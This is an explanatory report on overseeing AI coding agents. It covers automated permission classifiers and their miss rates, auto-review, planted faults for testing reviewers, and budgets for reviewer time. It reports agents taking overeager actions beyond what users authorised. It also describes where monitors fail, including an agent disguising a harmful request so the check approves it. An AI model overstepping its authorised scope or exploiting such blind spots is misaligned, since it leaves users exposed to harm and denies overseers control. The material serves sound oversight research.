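According to Anthropic, auto mode sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, proceed immediately, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Edits to files inside the project also proceed, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. A language model classifier allows or blocks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

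The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to give a quick yes or no and to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands. They don't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's hidden instructions.

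When the classifier blocks an action, it usually doesn't interrupt the user. The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

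Anthropic published these error rates for the original version. "Overeager" actions are ones in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 safe actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If Anthropic had sent the first stage's flags to a person instead, that person would have had to catch 89% of the flagged overeager actions to stop as many as the second stage does, while reviewing a queue of mostly false alarms. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands.

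The 17% is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

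An independent test found much higher miss rates when the user's request was vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old experiment files, without saying whose files they could delete. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope and blocked 19 of 52 that stayed within it. The automated checks approved 93% of out-of-scope actions in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Using a stronger model for the check didn't reliably help.

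Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checks had little basis for blocking them. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, such as which person's files the agent could delete, misses on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with this sentence in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

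Spending a little time defining the task may therefore protect a user better than spending much longer approving commands. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, while users have to think of the right restriction themselves. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own standing rules approved more overreaching actions than people who used the other designs.

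### Errors that a filter hides

Routing can leave the user with almost nothing to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the automated check. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. A second agent reviews the other 720, approves 713 and denies seven. The first agent finds another way to continue after four of the denials, and the user has to decide on the remaining three.

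This user would notice if the filter blocked something harmless, but would have no reason to look for a dangerous action among the 713 approvals. User complaints will therefore mostly be about false alarms, which puts pressure on the company to make the filter more lenient. The check caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it guarantees nothing. An agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

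The filter may also have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = share of all outputs that are faulty and get past the checker ÷ (share that are faulty × the checker's miss rate on faults from elsewhere)

Suppose 5% of an agent's code changes are faulty, and the checker misses 10% of faults that people planted. If it missed the agent's own faults at the same rate, 0.5% of all changes would be faulty and get through. If 1.5% do, the checker is three times as likely to miss the agent's faults as planted ones, so ρ is 3. Ghanem expects ρ to be above 1 when the agent and checker are models from the same family, but hasn't measured it. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker.

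Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose an untested design for finding the errors that filtering software hides. Their example is a submarine crew member who monitors cybersecurity alerts while operating the combat systems. The software would record every alert it handled alone and regularly make a person review a sample. It would also send fewer low-value alerts when the crew is busy, which it would infer from the submarine's depth, the number of nearby vessels and similar data.

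A random sample is more likely to include rare errors if it is drawn from the actions where errors are most likely. Suppose five of the 713 approved actions in OpenAI's illustration were dangerous and nothing in the sandbox was. A random sample of 100 of the 713 would have a 53% chance of including at least one of the five, while a sample of 100 from all 9,993 actions that ran would have a 5% chance. Most of the sample should therefore come from the riskier actions, with a few from the sandbox in case it is less safe than people think.

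Ghanem suggests that when there are many actions, auditing a sample afterwards may catch more dangers than asking a person to approve each one. This hypothesis is untested, and whether it holds depends on the sample size. A person who reviews every action and catches 14% of dangers does better than an auditor who catches 90% but sees only one action in ten, since that auditor catches about 9% overall. The auditor catches more only if the sample is larger than about 15%, unless the same fault recurs and finding it once is enough to stop it. An audit also comes too late to prevent irreversible damage.

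Ghanem decides which actions should still go to a person first by considering how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, how quickly a decision is needed, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Software could cut off a suspicious connection by itself because the block is temporary, but a change to the code that controls logins should wait for a person.

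### Measuring whether reviewers pay attention

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, with a way to check each one.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided | Planted faults caught without help |
| Time | The reviewer has longer than a competent review takes | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
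| Information | The reviewer has the evidence, its source and the AI's uncertainty | Gaps in the decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | The reviewer regularly meets faults | Planted faults caught over time; overrides compared with the AI's error rate |
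| Independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | The reviewer has a tested way to stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Only the competence and vigilance rows measure whether reviewers catch faults. A reviewer could satisfy the other five and still miss nearly every fault. Ghanem also writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, but that conclusion is fair only after the person has reviewed enough items. If the AI makes a mistake on one item in 1,000, a perfect reviewer who sees 200 items has an 82% chance of finding nothing to override.

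Review time, overrides and planted faults are much more informative together than separately. The table gives the most likely explanation for some combinations.

| Review time | Overrides | Planted faults caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The reviewer has become faster with practice |
| Falls | Fall | Fall | The reviewer has begun to skim |
| Steady | Fall | Steady | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
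| Steady | Rise | Steady | The AI makes more mistakes, or the reviewer refuses more safe items |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a way for an organisation to estimate how much its reviewers miss because of their workload. Reviewers first judge cases from the organisation's own history with plenty of time and resources, which establishes the right answers. The organisation then compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load. Asking reviewers how sure they are would add little, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were often confident about code whose fault they had missed.

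If software filters the reviewers' queue, an organisation should plant faults before the filter as well as after it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting them throughout the activity of AI agents and counting those that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers catch. If the monitors flag 80% of the faults and reviewers catch 70% of those, together they catch 56%. A test that planted faults only in the reviewers' queue would show a catch rate of 70%. The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the repair.

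### What planted faults do and cost

Planted faults can improve attention as well as measure it, because they counter the prevalence effect by making faults more common. Becker and colleagues had students search 250 images, 10% of which contained a target. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more images that all contained targets, raising the share with targets to a quarter. The students found more of the original targets, with hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that this happened because targets seemed more common, not because the students got feedback.

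Many airports already use the method. Software adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method lets screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Becker and colleagues add that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

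Planting targets takes up reviewers' time. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted images increased the number of searches by 20%, and students also spent about 8% longer on images without a target. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether planted targets are more useful than a second reader. They compared having two people search every image with having only one do so and using the time saved to search images with planted targets. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

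People with planted targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The two arrangements were designed to need equal work, but in the first experiment people with planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader arrangement. An organisation with no spare time might therefore gain even less than the results suggest. The study was small, with seven pairs of initial searchers in each experiment.

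Planting faults to measure reviewers' attention takes much less work than planting enough to make faults seem more common. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 requests a week at one minute each, and 1% are dangerous. Planting ten more dangerous requests a week adds ten minutes of review and gives 100 results in ten weeks, enough for a rough estimate of the team's detection rate. To make 10% of the requests dangerous, the company would have to plant 100 a week, which adds an hour and 40 minutes. Someone also has to invent realistic faults and make sure they do no harm if approved.

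*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted faults reveal little about whether reviewers would catch problems that nobody thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every planted sign error in a data analysis may still miss a badly chosen sample. Planting faults also does little to improve attention to other problems, because searchers improve mainly at finding targets like the planted ones. Ghanem advises keeping the set of planted faults secret and changing it regularly, since an adversary who learns which faults are planted can avoid them.

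Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such testing is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. A reviewer whose job depends on catching planted faults can catch more of them by refusing more items of every kind, so the employer also has to count refusals of safe items.

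### Supporting the reviewer's judgement

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues collect many ways to help people who oversee AI agents. They did not test any of them, but other research supports some.

| Proposal | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | The reviewer decides before seeing the AI's recommendation | Tested on single decisions, with mixed results |
| Questions at risky moments | The reviewer answers, for example, what would change their mind | Similar prompts reduced overreliance in an experiment |
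| Batch review | The reviewer sees a finished unit of related changes together | Proposed; users do reject whole plans more often than single commands |
| Breaks | The system ends long sessions | Tested in early vigilance experiments, where a half-hour break helped |
| Rotation | People alternate between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Proposed |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work | Proposed |
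| Tracking requests for evidence | The system records whether reviewers ask for more information as stakes rise | New proposal, untested |

The first two are cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the evidence, which is mixed. When people made single decisions, these steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. In another study, with 373 participants, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones most likely to skim.

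Reviewers may also resist steps meant to reduce overreliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Developers who can turn off permission prompts can probably also turn off questions that annoy them.

Friction takes time away from reviewing the case. The bank reviewer from earlier has six minutes for each of 60 loan decisions and catches 90% of the errors. If recording a first view takes a minute, five minutes remain, which is enough to catch about 85% on Lijo's search curve. The reviewer will catch as many errors as before only if the step makes each remaining minute at least a fifth more productive. Requiring the step only for the ten riskiest cases would reduce the time it takes from an hour a day to ten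 minutes.

The content of the step matters too, since a forced delay alone didn't eliminate the prevalence effect. It is hard for reviewers of coding agents to record their own view first, because the command they are reviewing is the AI's proposal. The closest equivalent is for the user to write down, before the agent starts, what it may change. Yang and colleagues found that automated checks can use such a statement effectively.

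### Limiting what arrives

An organisation can also limit how much work reaches its reviewers in the first place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If a team can properly review 20 changes a day and its agents produce 30, pausing a third of the agents' work keeps the queue from growing by 10 a day.

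Institutions that accept work from anyone have to restrict people they don't employ. Naito gives the example of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, and in 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. This limit holds down total submissions only as long as the number of submitters doesn't grow.

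Counting submissions also gives a ten-page patent application with three claims the same weight as a 120-page one with 50. Naito therefore proposes estimating the work from features that software can count, such as pages, claims and references, and capping the total. Submitters who exceed the cap would have to wait longer. No one has to judge the content to apply the cap, but this also means it delays good applications as much as bad ones.

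In Naito's simulations, this delays the point when work exceeds review capacity by a median of three years, compared with adding capacity alone. In most runs, the advantage disappears if the effect on the load fades within about six years. The simulations use assumed growth rates, so they illustrate the argument but don't forecast what would happen at a patent office.

An institution can make submitters do more of the checking. Developers at Microsoft rated authors' reviews of their own code changes among the most helpful strategies, and AppealMod, which had users fill in a form before moderators saw their appeals, cut the number of appeals reaching moderators by 70%. Such a form works partly because it takes effort to fill in, so it will screen out far fewer submissions if submitters have an AI system do it.

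### An attention budget for new rules

Anyone who proposes an oversight requirement, whether a lawmaker or a manager, should likewise state how many items it covers, how many minutes each item takes, and whose time it will use. If nobody adds hours, the proposal should also name the work that reviewers will stop doing, because otherwise reviewers will make that choice themselves.

Suppose a software company has ten reviewer hours a week for second approvals, and a second person spends three minutes on each of 200 routine changes. Five of the changes are faulty, and the second person catches two. Automatic tests would have caught most of those anyway, so the check by itself prevents one fault every two weeks. Each fault takes 20 staff hours to repair, so the check saves ten hours a week, the same number it uses.

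A manager now proposes a 15-minute check of the 40 changes a week that affect access to customer data. About one of these is faulty, nothing else would catch it, and the damage takes 50 hours to repair. Reviewers caught 60% of planted faults in a trial, so the new check would also take ten hours a week but save 30.

| Option | Reviewer hours per week | Repair hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the second approval | 10 | 10 |
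| Replace it with the new check | 10 | 30 |
| Do both in the same ten hours | 10 | 24 |
| Do both and add ten hours | 20 | 40 |

The third row is based on the assumptions that reviewers spend half as long on each item and that detection follows Lijo's curve. Adding the new check while keeping the old one is better than doing nothing, but worse than replacing the old check with the new one. Hiring someone for another ten hours would save only ten more hours of repairs.

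The comparison depends on estimates, so the manager should check how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. The new check would still match the old one if reviewers caught only 20% of the faults, or if a faulty change occurred only once every three weeks. The company could estimate how common such faults are by having an expert carefully review a sample of past changes.

Merging duplicate checks saves time without this trade-off. If a security rule and a privacy rule both require someone to read the same change, one reviewer with both skills can do it in a single reading and fill in one record. The company has to be sure the checks are duplicates, because two people looking for different faults in the same file aren't repeating each other's work.

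A company may also consider removing a check that never finds anything, but only after testing it with planted faults. If reviewers catch 90% of those and find no real fault in 1,000 items, the real fault rate is probably below about 0.3%. The company can then drop the check if such faults do little harm. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted faults, finding no real ones is very weak evidence that the items are sound, and the company needs to repair or replace the check.

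To make these decisions, an organisation needs records that most approval logs don't contain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether and how a person reviewed each AI output, how much AI helped with the review, which defects turned up later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. The organisation could then remove a check from a random half of the low-risk items and compare later defects in the two halves. It should count the hours saved as the benefit. It should not assume that reviewers will look harder at what remains, because the Baltimore hospital that removed a large share of its drug alerts saw no clear improvement in the response to the others.
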